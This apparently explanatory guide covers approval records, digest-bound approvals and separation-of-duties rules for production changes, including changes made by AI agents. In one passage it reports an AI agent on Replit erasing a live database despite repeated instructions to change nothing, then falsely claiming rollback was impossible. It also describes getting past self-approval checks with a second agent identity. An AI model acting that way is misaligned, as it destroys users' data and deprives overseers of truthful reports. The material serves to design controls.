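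The word "functions" could mean departments or roles in a single change. If it means departments, a colleague on the same team can't approve a change that the team requested and will implement. If it means roles, the colleague can, as long as they took no part in requesting or implementing it. Article 17 doesn't settle this, so a bank that relies on peer review within one team would be wise to ask its supervisor before adopting the more lenient reading. On either reading, the bank can't put unapproved software changes in "run and notify". The search-page release in the table could stay in that category only if the reviewer's approval counts as independent. Restarting a server is unaffected because it changes no software or setting.

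Smaller firms under the simplified regime of the Act (DORA) have a separate rule on change management, Article 38, which appears in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*.

Card companies and banks impose the payment card standard by contract, though it isn't a law. One of its several requirements on this subject, 6.2.3.1, applies when people manually review custom software before release, but not when the company relies on automated code review. It calls for a reviewer who isn't the author, and for management to review and approve the change. A person with formal responsibility for releases counts as management only if they are neither the author nor the reviewer. A release under this rule therefore takes at least three people, one more than peer review alone.

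Requirement 6.5.1 covers changes to live systems whether or not they involve custom code. According to WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.1*, the change procedure must include the reason for the change, its security impact, documented approval by authorised parties, testing, and a way to recover from failure. It does not require the authorised party to be someone other than the requester. Requirement 6.5.4 partly addresses this by separating roles between production and pre-production environments, so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. Where staff are few and hold several roles, the PCI Security Standards Council accepts additional procedures that provide accountability, such as giving a developer administrator rights in development but only an ordinary user account in production. The standard also requires authorised personnel to approve people's privileges, so granting access cannot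 be classed as "run freely" on the systems it covers.

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act sets a two-person rule for a narrow purpose, remote biometric identification. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with stored data. Under the current text, in European Commission's *Article 14*, the organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. An AI model can't be one of the two, because the Act specifies natural persons. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

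This duty doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). For the uses listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, they now apply from 2 December 2027.

One of the two people who confirm a match may be the person operating the system, according to a recital in the Act quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A guard who runs the search and a colleague who checks the match would satisfy the rule, so it is closer to requiring one independent approver than two. An organisation that copies a legal rule into its own classes should check who counts as an approver under that rule.

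### When an action lands in the wrong class

An action placed in too low a class runs without anyone asking whether it should. Most runs do no harm, but one may eventually do serious damage. Placing an action in too high a class does a little harm every day, because releases wait, reviewers have less time for other requests, and small changes collect into large batches. Delay can also be dangerous. The payment card standard requires companies to install patches for critical vulnerabilities within a month of release, and a patch that waits three weeks for approval gives attackers three more weeks to exploit the vulnerability.

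People also learn to bypass classes that are too strict. AWS warns that teams bypass heavy approval processes in emergencies, which is a reason to provide a logged emergency override. NDTV's *Amazon Announces 90-Day Code Safety Reset Amid AI-Related Outages. Know Details*, which relays Business Insider, reports that Amazon's internal documents attributed an outage on 5 March 2026, with 6.3 million lost orders, to a production change that somebody deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. It doesn't explain why the person skipped the process. The right remedy would depend on whether they were in a hurry, didn't know the rule, or used a tool that let them deploy without approval.

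The harm from strict classes is easier to overlook, so someone should regularly review the classes for evidence that they are too strict or too loose. They can check a sample of actions from the two lower classes for any that needed an approver, and use waiting times and bypasses to find where the upper classes are too wide. A low refusal rate is harder to interpret because the requests may be harmless or approvers may not be reading them.

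Splitting a large action into smaller ones can get around a limit based on size. At the company in the table, a payment of £250,000 to a new supplier needs two approvers, but five payments of £50,000 to the same supplier need only one each. Likewise, an irreversible deletion of 1.8 million customer records could go through as 2,000 runs of 900 records. Each run would fall under the 1,000-person limit, need only one approver, and look small and sensible to that approver.

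Splitting a large action into smaller ones is often innocent. Engineers delete rows in small batches because one huge deletion can lock a database, and an AI agent may do the same without considering the approval limit. Banning batches would make the work more dangerous, so the approver should approve the total once and let the batches run until they reach it.

To catch totals that nobody declared, the program that assigns classes has to add up related actions over a period and compare the total with the limit. It could add up all payments to one supplier in 30 days, or all rows deleted from one table in a week, regardless of which account requested them. Irreversible actions need a longer period, because a patient thief or a misconfigured scheduled job can stay under any daily limit indefinitely.

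Adding up works only for actions of the same kind. Granting a colleague access, exporting a file and emailing it to an outside address may each be classed as modest in impact, but together they can take the customer database out of the company. No simple limit catches such a sequence. The payment card standard similarly warns that several low- or medium-risk vulnerabilities on the same system can add up to a critical one. A practical precaution is to judge each request by what the requester could do with it given the access they already have. For example, a request to export customer data needs closer review if it comes from an engineer who can already email files outside the company.

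## Writing the approval record

Suppose Chen agrees to Asha's deletion and types "LGTM, approved" in the team's chat. LGTM is code review shorthand for "looks good to me". Chen may have thought hard about the request, but the program that runs the script can't check the command it receives against that message. If the script deletes the wrong records, nobody can show what Chen agreed to.

An approval record stores who approved which effect, for whom, on what evidence, under what conditions, and when the approval expires. The executor checks the action against it before the run, and investigators need it afterwards, perhaps years later, when the people involved have forgotten the details or left the company.

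### The fields, and what fails without them

| Field | What can go wrong if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Exact effect | The approver agrees to a goal, such as "tidy up old customers", and the executor decides what it means |
| Target | A command meant for staging runs on production |
| Code version | Somebody edits the script after the approval and runs the new version |
| Resolved parameters | The executor types 4 months instead of 24 |
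| Requester, and the person an agent acts for | Nobody can tell whether Asha wanted the deletion or an agent proposed it |
| Executor | Anyone who finds the approval can use it |
| Approver | Nobody can check whether that person had authority over the data |
| Meaning of the approval | An opinion on the code passes for permission to run it |
| Evidence seen | Nobody knows whether the approver saw 12,000 rows or 1.8 million |
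| Conditions | The run goes ahead although the system has changed |
| Rollback plan | Staff work out how to restore the data while customers wait |
| Policy version | The rules change, and nobody can tell whether one approver was enough that day |
| Time given | The approval may have come after the run |
| Expiry | Permission for this afternoon still works in the spring |
| Number of uses | One approval covers a second run |
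| Final outcome | The record shows what the approver allowed and nothing about what happened |

The exact effect is often the hardest field to fill in, because people and agents usually start from a goal. *Authorization you build*, UT Austin's lecture slides on controlling AI agents, gives the example "fix grades and notify everyone". An agent given this goal and live credentials works out the targets, values and recipients while it is already acting, so the teacher who agreed to the goal has not agreed to any particular grade or email.

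The slides recommend that the agent prepare the action and then stop. Their sample request to publish a make-up quiz includes the course, the quiz, the student, the opening and closing times and a fingerprint of the questions. It also requires that the quiz is still unpublished and that nobody has attempted it. A teacher can object to any of these details before the student sees the quiz.

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from a Chinese security company, proposes a similar standard in a specification for high-risk AI actions. Every value that affects the action must be final before a decision, so a plan, a half-completed command or a target to be chosen later isn't ready for one. Changing any of those values creates a different action that needs a new decision.

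Wu and colleagues also say the evidence field must state what evidence the policy required, as well as what the approver received. Otherwise, readers can miss that something is lacking. For example, a dry run and Ben's code review might look thorough even though the company's rules also called for a check by the legal team. Wu and colleagues classify each required item as valid, unknown, missing, expired or conflicting, and only valid items count towards an approval.

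The policy version entry must always refer to the same text. An entry such as "current rules" does not work, because it will refer to different rules once the policy changes.

An approval also shouldn't outlast the evidence behind it. If the company trusts a dry run for six hours, an approval that lasts two days would let somebody act on a count the company considers out of date. The sample approval in the slides expires after 15 minutes. That suits a quick action with the approver available, but would be awkward for a deletion that has to wait for a quiet period.

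To limit how many times an approval can be used, designers often give it a nonce, a random number that the system should accept only once. Wu and colleagues point out that a nonce alone does not prevent reuse, because two servers could both accept it unless they share an up-to-date list of used approvals. In the researchers' tests of their own software, 32 simultaneous attempts to use one permission produced exactly one transfer in each of 100 trials. This small demonstration kept its list in one computer's memory, so it supports the logic but is little evidence about a large live system.

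The approval record has to take the final outcome from the system that changed. UT Austin's slides describe a July 2025 incident at SaaStr, a community for software businesses, in which an AI agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies. The agent then reported that a rollback was impossible, but a restore worked. The agent's account was the only record of what it had done. UT Austin therefore recommends a receipt that lists the predicted effects beside the observed ones, with the identifiers of the objects that changed. For a deletion, the database's log and a fresh count of the rows would provide the observed effects and the identifiers.

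### What a signature means

The word "approved" in Chen's chat message is also ambiguous. Chen might have meant that the script looked fine, that deleting old customers was a good idea, or that Asha could start.

In 1997, the US Food and Drug Administration set conditions for accepting electronic signatures. The rules, 21 CFR Part 11, apply to electronic records that the agency's regulations require, such as those of drug manufacturers. Section 11.50 in eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997) requires a signed record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, such as "review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". This information must appear on every display and printout of the record, so a company can't keep it only in a database column that readers never see.

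Review and approval are separate meanings in that list, so Ben would sign Asha's work for the first and Chen for the second.

A one-word meaning for a signature, such as "review", may still be too vague. A company told BioPharm International that an auditor had objected to its often having up to ten reviewers. The company listed their names and titles but didn't define what each was responsible for reviewing. When ten people sign for "review", each can assume that someone else checked the dangerous part. It is better to record the question each signer answered, such as "May this run delete these records today?"

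Section 11.70 requires companies to link signatures to their records so that nobody can cut out, copy or transfer a signature "by ordinary means" to falsify a record. A chat message doesn't meet this standard, because anyone can paste "approved" under a different request. Many ticket systems have a less obvious version of this problem. If Asha edits the description after Chen approves the ticket, the ticket still shows Chen's approval of text that Chen never saw.

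Other parts of the regulation are useful in any approval system. Each signature belongs to one person, and nobody else may reuse it, which rules out a shared "operations" account. An automatic log must also record each change and its time, and later entries may not obscure earlier ones. A correction to Chen's record would therefore appear as a new entry, with the original still legible.

### Approvals tied to an amount and a payee

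Part 11 requires a link between signature and record but, unlike EU payment law, does not specify which details of an action the record must contain. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) governs strong customer authentication, the check people often complete in a banking app when they pay online. The payer proves their identity with at least two of three kinds of evidence: something they know, something they have, and a physical trait such as a fingerprint. This generates an authentication code that the bank may accept only once.

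For remote payments, Article 5 adds a requirement called dynamic linking. The payer must know the amount and the payee, the code must be specific to both, and changing either must invalidate the code. Suppose a customer approves €400 for a plumber, and malicious software replaces the plumber's account number with another. An identity check alone would let the payment through, but under dynamic linking the bank must refuse it because the code is tied to the original payee.

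The bank must also protect the displayed information from alteration throughout the process. Otherwise, the software could show the customer one payment and obtain a valid code for another.

A recital in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) suggests one-time passwords, digital signatures or other cryptographic methods, but the regulation doesn't require a particular technology.

The rule for batch payments is the closest to Asha's deletion. When a payer approves many payments together, the code must be specific to the total amount and the specified payees. The market was concerned about how to do this when a batch might contain thousands of different account numbers, according to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority. Software can tie one code to a list of any length, as the digest method below shows. Helping a person understand the list is harder, because nobody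 will read thousands of account numbers. A total, a breakdown by category and a few sample entries would help.

Article 14 lets one approval cover several payments. A payer must authenticate when creating, changing or first starting a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee, but the bank may skip the check for later payments in the series. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* would allow similar reuse of approvals for routine actions by AI agents. A reviewer can approve a pattern once if the approval is limited to a specific command, form of input or resource, and can be revoked. AWS advises against approving all future operations of a type without limiting their inputs. For higher-risk actions, it would either rule out pattern approvals or have reviewers reconfirm them regularly.

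A monthly deletion of customer records is safer with a single-use approval for each run than with one approval for the whole series, because the same 24-month rule selects different records every month.

The EU is replacing the directive behind these payment rules. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December 2026, and most of the new provisions won't apply until late 2028 or 2029.

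### From an action to a digest

Amount and payee describe nearly everything that matters about a payment. A deletion also depends on the database, the cutoff date and the version of the script, so the approval has to cover those as well. Software can do this with a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes. Git's commit identifiers work this way. For Asha's deletion, the steps are:

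1. *Fill in every value.* The requester's software turns "24 months" into a date, "production" into the address of one database, and the name of a branch into a commit identifier.
2. *Write the action in a standard form.* The form has fixed field names in a fixed order and only one way of writing dates and numbers. Otherwise "20/10/2024" and "2024-10-20" would give different digests for the same cutoff.
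3. *Compute the digest.* A standard function such as SHA-256 turns the text into 64 characters, whatever its length.
4. *Approve that digest.* When Chen agrees, the system stores the digest with Chen's identity, the time and the expiry.
5. *Compare before execution.* The executor puts the action it is about to carry out in the same standard form, computes its digest and refuses to continue if the two differ.

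In simplified notation, Wu and colleagues define the identity of an action *x* as *id(x) = H(C(x))*, where *C* puts the action in standard form and *H* computes the digest. The executor may carry out an action *y* under an approval for *x* only if *id(y) = id(x)*.

The method requires that equivalent descriptions of an action produce the same standard form, and that finding two different actions with the same digest be practically impossible. Without the first property, the executor may refuse a legitimate run because of a difference in date format, which is annoying but safe. Without the second, an attacker could substitute another action unnoticed.

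The worked example is a transfer of USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. A company's finance staff ask to send Alice up to 10,000 units, but the action submitted for a decision is one transfer of exactly 7,500 units with a maximum fee of 25. Changing the recipient to Bob changes the digest, so the existing approval no longer works.

The fields in an approval record determine which later changes require a new approval. In an exercise from the UT Austin slides, an automated course tool is ready to publish grades for 120 students, and one score changes after the approval. If the approval covers only the course, the assignment and the number of students, it still matches, because none of those has changed. Adding a digest of the score file to the record would cause a mismatch, and the teacher would have to decide again.

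A digest protects only what the standard form contains. If Asha's script reads the database address from a setting on her laptop and the form has no field for it, a run on staging and a run on production would have the same digest. Wu and colleagues hold the form's designer responsible for identifying every field that can affect the operation, and admit that no form is guaranteed to cover unknown effects.

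A matching digest also doesn't show that the request was correct. Atlassian's list of identifiers was wrong before anybody ran the script, so a digest of that list would have matched while the script deleted 883 sites. Wu and colleagues say their method doesn't establish that the request reflects what a person wanted, that the evidence is true or that the executor does the job properly.

The digest covers only the action, so somebody could still extend the approval's expiry or replace the approver's name. Chen's digital signature should therefore cover those fields as well as the digest, or the system should store the whole record where nobody can alter it.

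Row counts need separate treatment because the number of matching records may differ slightly between the dry run and the deletion, as staff and customers keep changing the live database. The basic version of Wu and colleagues' specification accepts only one fully specified action and leaves ranges to a future extension.

One way to limit the approval to specific rows is to save the identifiers of all 1.8 million rows during the dry run, include a digest of that list in the record, and delete only those rows. Asha's script selects rows by date, so this would need new code and another code review. The list can also go out of date, for instance if a customer on it places an order after the dry run.

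The alternative is to approve the selection rule with limits on the count. With a 5% tolerance on 1.8 million rows, the executor would continue only if it found between 1,710,000 and 1,890,000. The limits belong in the standard form, where nobody can widen them without changing the digest. They would stop a run on staging, which has 12,000 rows, and probably one with a seriously wrong cutoff. If somebody imported 60,000 old-looking records, the new total of 1,860,000 would still be within the range, so the record needs a separate condition to catch that.

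Teams shouldn't assume that their agent software produces an approval record that a third party can verify. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) examined ten systems for running agents and judged that none of them does.

### What the approver should read

A digest isn't human-readable, so Chen approves based on the text on the screen. If that text is the agent's summary, the action that runs can match the recorded digest and still differ from what Chen agreed to.

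The agent's summary might be "Removes customer records that are past the retention period." This leaves out the database, the date and the number of rows. It may also describe what everyone intended instead of what the command does. An agent that has spent an hour discussing expired records could easily write the same sentence about a command that uses a retention period of 4 months instead of 24.

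A program should generate the main text from the same standard form it uses for the digest. For the correct command, Chen would read "Delete 1,800,000 rows from the customers table in the production database: all records dated before 20 October 2024." If somebody had typed 4, the date would be 20 June 2026 and the count would probably be much higher, either of which would give Chen a good reason to stop.

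The program has to look up information as well as copy it. A database address means little to most data owners, so the page should show "production" and keep the address available for anyone who wants it. The page should also give names for identifiers and show how many items a selection rule matches in the live system.

Generated text describes what an action will do but not why. AWS warns that reviewers can't make an informed decision if they see only the proposed action, without the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences. It recommends saving the full material before notifying the reviewer, and highlighting the main factors because raw logs are too long to read.

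The agent's explanation can therefore appear below the generated text, where Chen can compare the two. If they conflict, Chen should refuse the request and ask why. The system should also store the exact wording it displayed, since a later version of the program might describe the same action differently.

### The complete record for Asha's deletion

Asha's team has practised a restore and will copy the rows to a holding table before deleting them, so the example company's rules require one approver. All times in this invented record are UTC.

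| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact effect | Delete all customer records dated before 20 October 2024; 1,800,000 rows in the dry run |
| Target | The customers table in the production database |
| Code version | Commit 4f2c9e1, with the full identifier in the stored copy |
| Resolved parameters | Retention period 24 months; cutoff 20 October 2024; production database address |
| Requester | Coding agent, acting for Asha |
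| Executor | Database maintenance service, under its own account |
| Approver | Chen, owner of the customer data |
| Meaning of the approval | "I permit this run and accept the loss of these records. I have not reviewed the code." |
| Evidence required and seen | Ben's code review approval of 4f2c9e1; production dry run at 12:40; report of the practice restore on 19 October; legal team's list of records to keep, dated 20 October |
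| Conditions | A new count finds 1,710,000 to 1,890,000 rows; none is on the legal team's list; nobody has imported customers since 12:40; the holding table contains a copy of every selected row |
| Rollback plan | Copy the rows back from the holding table, available until 19 November; the practice restore took 50 minutes; Chen or the duty database engineer may order it |
| Policy version | Production action rules, version 12: one independent approver |
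| Time given | 20 October 2026, 13:05; Chen received the request at 12:52 |
| Expiry | 17:05 the same day; the run must start before then |
| Number of uses | One; a run that stops partway uses up the approval |
| Digest of the action and conditions | Begins 7be2c04d |
| Final outcome | Ran from 14:10 to 14:46; digest matched; database log shows 1,799,640 rows deleted; holding table contains the same number |

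The executor deleted 360 fewer rows than the dry run had found, a difference of 0.02%. A much narrower tolerance would have worked here, and Chen could reasonably ask for 1% next time.

The entries for expiry and number of uses prevent arguments during the run. The expiry applies to the start of a deletion, so one that starts at 17:00 may continue after 17:05. If the script crashes after deleting 40% of the rows, Asha can't restart it until Chen permits another run. About 1,080,000 rows would remain, well below the lower limit, and Chen should first find out what went wrong.

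People shouldn't have to type the whole record. If they had to complete a long form by hand, they would soon start copying answers. Programs can supply the commit, parameters, counts, times and digest, while Asha writes the rollback plan. Chen mainly needs to read the generated text and the evidence, add any conditions and decide whether to approve the action.

The record should also contain no passwords or customer data. Keeping a copy of the 1.8 million deleted records in the approval system would defeat the purpose of deleting them.

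### What "LGTM, approved" leaves out

Suppose a customer complains on 10 November that their account has disappeared, and the investigator finds only Chen's chat message. It shows which account sent the message and when. From the message alone, the investigator couldn't learn:

- whether Chen was approving the code, the general idea or a particular run;
- whether Chen expected the script to run on staging or production;
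- which cutoff date Chen had agreed to, and how many rows Chen expected to lose;
- whether somebody changed the script after Chen replied;
- whether the request came from Asha or the agent, and which of them was supposed to run the script;
- whether Chen had seen a dry run, a restore test or the legal team's list;
- whether the permission had expired, or already been used, by the time of the run;
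- which rules applied, and whether they required a second approver;
- what the script deleted, and whether anyone could still restore it.

Other records may hold some of the answers. The database log could show what the script deleted, and earlier messages might show what Asha had asked for. If Chen had typed the same words in a GitHub review, the pull request would at least show which code they referred to. The investigator would have to rely on people's memories for the rest, and after a serious loss, people have a reason to remember the approval as narrower or broader than it was.

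The full record would contain the answer to every question on the list, but it can't prove that Chen read the evidence. AWS recommends logging both when the reviewer received the request and when they replied, which at least sets an upper limit on the time they spent on it. For Chen that limit was 13 minutes, and the record would also have shown a reply sent after six seconds.

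## Deciding who counts as the same party and barring self-approval

The approval record for Asha's deletion has separate fields for the requester, the executor and the approver, but three names don't prove that more than one party was involved. Asha could start a second AI agent and tell it to approve the first agent's request. The record would look complete even though only Asha had considered the deletion.

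### The rule against self-approval

When an action needs an independent approver, the approver must not be:

- the requester;
- an author of the change, including whoever chose its values;
- the last person to alter the change;
- the person who directed an agent in any of this work;
- any account that one of these people or agents controls.

The last person to edit a change is also one of its authors. Many systems record only the person who opened the pull request, so it helps to list the last editor separately. For example, a colleague who corrects one date in a deletion script after the review may have changed which records it deletes.

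Most approval software compares account names. That worked fairly well when each engineer had one account and typed their own commands. An engineer may now also command an agent with its own account, and hold the key to a service account (one used by a program, such as a nightly job). These accounts have different names, but the same person can control them all. Conversely, when an agent works under a person's permissions, as Kiro apparently did in the Amazon outage, both appear in the log under one name.

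Comparing names can fail to show whether the approver is a separate party. In the forum thread *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*, a user of Cursor, an AI coding tool, describes an automation that approves low-risk pull requests and assigns reviewers to riskier ones. It couldn't approve pull requests that other Cursor automations had opened, so the user considered giving it a separate GitHub identity with its own key. This may be harmless for small documentation fixes, but it would get past the name comparison without adding a second party, since the same user would have set up both automations.

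A better test traces each account to the people behind it. For a person or account *x*, let *H(x)* be the set of people who can make *x* act without anyone else's agreement. For an action *a*, let *P(a)* contain every person and account that requested it, wrote it, last altered it or directed an agent that did. *H(P(a))* is then everyone behind any member of *P(a)*. A proposed approver *v* is independent only if

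*H(v) ≠ ∅* and *H(v) ∩ H(P(a)) = ∅*.

At least one known person must be behind the approver, and nobody behind the approver may also be behind the request or the change. Without the requirement for a known person, a forgotten service account with no recorded owner could approve anything, because there would be nobody behind it to match against the people behind the request or the change.

Someone controls an account if they hold its password or key, give it instructions that it follows, or can edit the code or settings that determine its decisions. If Asha can rewrite the rules of a shared approval program, she is one of the people who control it. A manager who pressures Ben doesn't control him in this sense, because Ben can still refuse.

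Taken literally, this definition treats an administrator who can reset passwords as the party controlling every account in the company, so nobody could approve that administrator's requests. A workable compromise is to treat administrators as controlling only the accounts they have taken over, by resetting a password or issuing a key, and to have somebody else read the log of those events.

In the example, *P(a)* contains Asha and her coding agent, and Asha is the only person behind either of them.

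| Proposed approver | People behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asha | Asha | Refuse: she directed the agent |
| Her coding agent | Asha | Refuse: it wrote the script and made the request |
| A second agent she starts, with its own account | Asha | Refuse, even if it uses a different AI model |
| Ben | Ben | Independent, unless he altered the script or told an agent to |
| Chen | Chen | Independent |

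An approver needs authority as well as independence. Ben passes the test for independence, but he doesn't own the customer data, so he could approve the deletion only if Chen or the company had given him that authority.

Whether Chen can approve this run depends on who asked for it. If Chen had asked Asha for it, Chen would also be a requester, and somebody else with authority over the data would have to approve it. A general policy of keeping records for 24 months doesn't make Chen the requester of every deletion that follows from it.

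The test leaves out the executor, which only carries out what the approver permits. A financial firm covered by Article 17 of the EU's technical rules would have to add the executor to *P(a)*, because those rules also require the approver to be independent of whoever implements the change.

### Fixed and per-action separation

An organisation can apply the rule in two ways. Under fixed separation, developers can request production actions, a different group can approve them, and nobody belongs to both groups. Per-action separation, which Nash and Poland described as dynamic, lets a person request and approve actions, but not do both for the same action. For example, Asha could approve Ben's deletion on Monday and ask him to approve hers on Tuesday.

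Fixed separation is easier to check because an auditor can compare two lists of names without knowing who wrote which script. It also works if the history of a change is incomplete, since a developer can't approve any change, whoever wrote it.

Fixed roles require more staff than per-action separation. A team with fixed roles needs four people, two who can request and two who can approve, to keep working when any one person is away. With per-action separation, three are enough, because any two of them can approve each other's requests. Fixed roles can also exclude the people who know the system best, since they often write its code.

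Per-action separation depends on an accurate record of who did what, and ordinary work can make that record inaccurate. *Merge request approval settings*, from the code hosting service GitLab, describes one example (merge requests are GitLab's name for pull requests). If someone rebases another person's commits, replaying them on top of newer code, Git records the person who rebased as the committer. The original committer may then be able to approve the changes, even under a setting that bars committers from approving.

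The two kinds of separation work well together. In Microsoft Entra, which manages accounts and permissions, Privileged Identity Management grants powerful roles for a limited time. According to Microsoft, approvers can't approve their own requests to activate a role, which is per-action separation. Service principals, the identities that software uses, can't approve requests at all, which is fixed separation. Microsoft's *Approve activation requests for group members and owners* states the same restrictions for group membership. Asha's second agent couldn't approve requests in Entra if it used a service principal, and no one would have to work out who controlled it. If it used Asha's login or a colleague's, Entra would treat it as that person.

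### Whether Ben may give both approvals

Ben reviewed Asha's code and didn't write any of it, so the rule alone doesn't stop him from also giving the operational approval. Two parties would still have taken part, but the company would lose a third person who might notice something Ben missed.

The loss is greatest where both decisions depend on the same assumption. If Ben misread the condition that selects old records, he will probably interpret the dry-run result with the same misunderstanding, and 1.8 million may seem reasonable to him. He may also be reluctant to refuse a script he has already called sound. A dishonest requester would need to deceive or recruit only one colleague instead of two.

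Using Ben has some advantages. He knows how the script behaves, can tell whether the command matches the code he read, and can decide sooner than someone who has to learn the background. A third person would probably add little to a decision to restart a service that Ben's own team runs.

Ben may give both approvals if the action needs only one independent approver and he has authority over the live system, sees the evidence on the actual run and records two separate decisions. If the action needs two independent approvers, Ben may be one of them, but the other should be someone who didn't review the code. Some rules are stricter. For example, when the payment card standard requires manual code review, the manager who approves the release can't be the reviewer.

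Ben can also lose his independence during the review. If he pushes a correction to the branch, he becomes an author and the last person to alter the change. Asha is already excluded, so a third person has to approve. The same applies if he tells Asha's agent to make the correction.

### GitHub's rule for work done by Copilot

GitHub faced this problem with its AI coding agent, Copilot, which opens pull requests under its own name. If GitHub compared only account names, the person who gave Copilot a task could approve the result as though a colleague had written it. GitHub prevents this when a repository requires approvals, but it has changed how it describes the rule.

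Under GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*, as of July 2025, people who assigned an issue (a description of a task or bug) to Copilot couldn't approve the resulting pull request. By May 2026, GitHub described the rule as covering anyone who asks Copilot to create a pull request. That person could now approve it, but the approval wouldn't count towards the required number.

The September 2026 version of GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* no longer mentions who asked for the work. It warns that "your approval of a Copilot pull request won't count toward the required number" and that another reviewer must approve. Read literally, this warning applies to every reviewer, so no approval of a Copilot pull request would count. GitHub probably means the person whose review Copilot requests when it finishes, who will usually be the person who set the task. A team that relies on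 the rule should test it with two accounts.

An approval that GitHub accepts but doesn't count can mislead people. A colleague who sees the approval may not realise that it came from the person who directed the agent.

The May version also leaves a gap, because GitHub's wording excludes the person who asked for the pull request but doesn't mention people who direct later changes. Anyone with write access can request a change by mentioning Copilot in a comment on the pull request, and Copilot will by default push it to the same branch. Suppose Asha asks Copilot for the deletion script and Ben, while reviewing it, tells Copilot to use a different date column. Ben has now directed part of the work, but nothing in GitHub's description prevents his approval from counting. He should leave the approval to someone else, or describe the problem and let Asha decide how Copilot should fix it.

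GitHub keeps some of the information that a better check would need. Since June 2026, its automatically generated release notes have credited both Copilot and the developer who asked for the pull request, rather than Copilot alone (GitHub, *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests*, 2026). Approval software needs the same link between agent and person, both for the original request and for every later instruction.

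Copilot can also be the approver. GitHub (2026) has extended its automatic code review to pull requests from Copilot's own agent, and *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (GitHub, 2026) introduces an option, off by default, to count Copilot's approvals.

### Defaults, and who can change them

Other settings vary by platform and by the decision they protect. The table draws on GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* and *Deployments and environments*, GitLab's page about merge requests and its *Deployment approvals*, and Microsoft's documentation for Entra and for Azure DevOps, its service for hosting and deploying code. The Azure DevOps sources are Microsoft's guide to branch policies, which covers merging, and *Define approvals and checks*, which covers deployment.

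| Decision | Whose approval doesn't count by default | Optional restriction | Who can weaken the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging on GitHub | The account that opened the pull request; for Copilot's work, the person who asked for it | The last person to push | Administrators and others with permission to edit rules, who can also let chosen users or apps bypass them |
| Deploying with GitHub | Nobody's | Whoever started the deployment | Administrators, who can bypass the rules unless a setting forbids it |
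| Merging on GitLab | The creator of the merge request | Anyone who added a commit | The creator, for that one request, unless a setting prevents it; project maintainers |
| Deploying with GitLab | Whoever triggered the pipeline | None needed for that person | Maintainers and owners, with a checkbox; GitLab administrators can approve any deployment |
| Merging in Azure DevOps (Microsoft) | The creator of the pull request | The last person to push | Project administrators and others with permission to edit policies |
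| Deploying in Azure DevOps (Microsoft) | Depends on how the approval is set up | Whoever started the run | Administrators of the protected resource, who can also bypass the check |
| Activating a role in Entra (Microsoft) | The requester and all service principals | None needed for them | Privileged Role Administrators, who can stop requiring approval for the role |

The options that exclude the last person to push deal with work added after a review. Suppose Ben approves Asha's script and she then pushes one more line. Under GitHub's option, the pull request now needs approval from someone other than Asha, because she pushed last. GitHub offers this option as a compromise for complex pull requests with many reviewers, because it doesn't cancel all the older approvals. For teams worried that someone will add unapproved content to an approved pull request, GitHub considers it safer to cancel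 approvals whenever the content changes.

Azure DevOps has a similar weakness by default. The creator's vote doesn't count, but anyone else who can push to the branch can add commits and vote to approve the result. If two engineers each write half of a change, the one who didn't open the pull request can provide the required approval.

GitHub's deployment settings can bar approval by whoever starts a deployment, who may not have written any of the code. Until GitHub added this option in October 2023, a required reviewer could start a deployment and approve it too, according to GitHub's *Actions* (2023). If Asha writes a change and Ben starts its deployment, the option stops Ben from approving it, but Asha still can if she is a required reviewer. Someone else may have reviewed her code, but she alone would approve its release to production.

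GitLab's default has the same effect when merging triggers the deployment. *Add approval settings "Prevent approval by MR merge triggerer" for Protect Environment*, the request that led to GitLab's checkbox for self-approval, argues that some teams let only an engineering lead or another trusted person merge, and that this person could safely approve the deployment too. This is fair if the lead read a colleague's change before merging it, because two people have then considered it. It doesn't apply when leads merge their own code, and the checkbox doesn't distinguish between these cases.

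A team can fill this gap by adding the commit authors to the check. GitHub has a preview feature that lets an outside program decide whether a deployment may proceed, and that program could compare the approver with everyone who contributed to the release.

These settings don't stop anyone who can switch them off. An administrator can remove the rule, approve their own action and then restore the rule. GitLab lets organisations that run their own copy lock the settings for every project, and GitLab's *Merge request approvals* explains that project maintainers then can't allow authors or committers to approve their own work. The people who control the whole installation can still allow it, which is one reason why changes to approval rules need two approvers.

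Settings can also change by accident. Microsoft, which has hundreds of thousands of repositories, reports that configuration often drifts when people manage it by hand (Microsoft, 2026). It relies on automated checks to find and correct policies that differ from the intended ones. The checks should run often and keep a record, because a nightly check can miss a rule that someone switches off for ten minutes. In Azure DevOps, the checks panel shows who bypassed a deployment check, which helps an investigator but doesn't stop the deployment.

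### Where to enforce the rule

Software can enforce the rule on the page where people click "approve" or in the service that records the approval. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) enforces it in the service. It is a specification for collections of documents that AI agents may consult, such as a company's purchasing rules. Each document is either a draft or published, and agents receive only published ones.

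In ContextNest, an Editor can read and change documents, and a Reviewer can also approve them. Its authorial separation rule bars a version's author from changing that version from draft to published. This per-action separation lets a Reviewer edit one document and approve another, but not approve a version they wrote.

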